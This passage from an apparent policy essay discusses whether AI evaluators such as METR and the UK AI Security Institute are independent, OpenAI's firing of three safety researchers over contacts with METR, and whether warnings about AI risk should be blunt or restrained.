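Critics doubt the independence of AI evaluators such as METR for opposite reasons. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Such ties might make evaluators lenient. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that others attack evaluators for their links to effective altruism, which might make them too ready to see danger. Employing evaluators with different views would help with both problems.

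The UK's AI Security Institute is funded by the government and has no model to sell, so its test of Claude Mythos gave outsiders a reason to believe Anthropic's claim about hacking. But the institute has depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily, and the government wants AI investment. In February 2025, ministers announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day they gave the institute its present name.

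Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On October 9 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation found they had violated policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

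Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company needs to protect its secrets, some of which could help attackers. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the firings may discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, who would then learn less from the same formal access. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, which staff could appeal to someone outside the company, would protect both sides.

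### The case for sounding the alarm

Some people think advice like this teaches those who expect a catastrophe to sound as if they don't. Listeners judge danger partly by tone. If a researcher believes there is a substantial chance that everyone will die, and says so in a dry, formal tone, listeners may reasonably conclude that she doesn't mean it. Nate Soares argued in a 2025 essay that people worried about AI should state their fears plainly and without embarrassment. In his experience, audiences respond better to that than to an apologetic version.

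Understatement has also done harm. On March 31, 2009, after months of small earthquakes near the Italian city of L'Aquila, a civil protection official told residents that the situation was favorable. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people, and some of their relatives said the victims had stayed indoors because of the reassurance. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues (2013) argued that climate scientists had often underestimated changes because their profession values restraint, a habit they called "erring on the side of least drama." A company may also have a commercial reason for restraint.

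The tetanus experiment also gives some support to the case for frightening, blunt warnings. Another group of students received the map and instructions but no frightening booklet, and none of them got vaccinated. Coxon's blunt posts reached far more people than any safety report, and senators responded to the posts.

Those who favor moderation can answer that a warning can get attention without being believed. Campaigners who exaggerate risk giving their critics something to use against them, as Monsanto did with its claim about safety testing. People who already suspect a sales pitch will treat each dramatic phrase as proof of one. An alarmed government may also act quickly and badly, for example by adopting rules that protect the largest companies.

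A warning can be both precise and alarming, as in "I think there is a 10% chance that this kills everyone, and here is why." L'Aquila is a reason to avoid unfounded reassurance, but it doesn't justify overstating the evidence. The two sides therefore disagree less about wording than about what to do when the evidence is thin. People who want to sound the alarm think that by the time a finding has been tested, it could be too late to act. People who want moderation think that the public will listen to only so many untested warnings, and may have stopped listening when the most important one comes.
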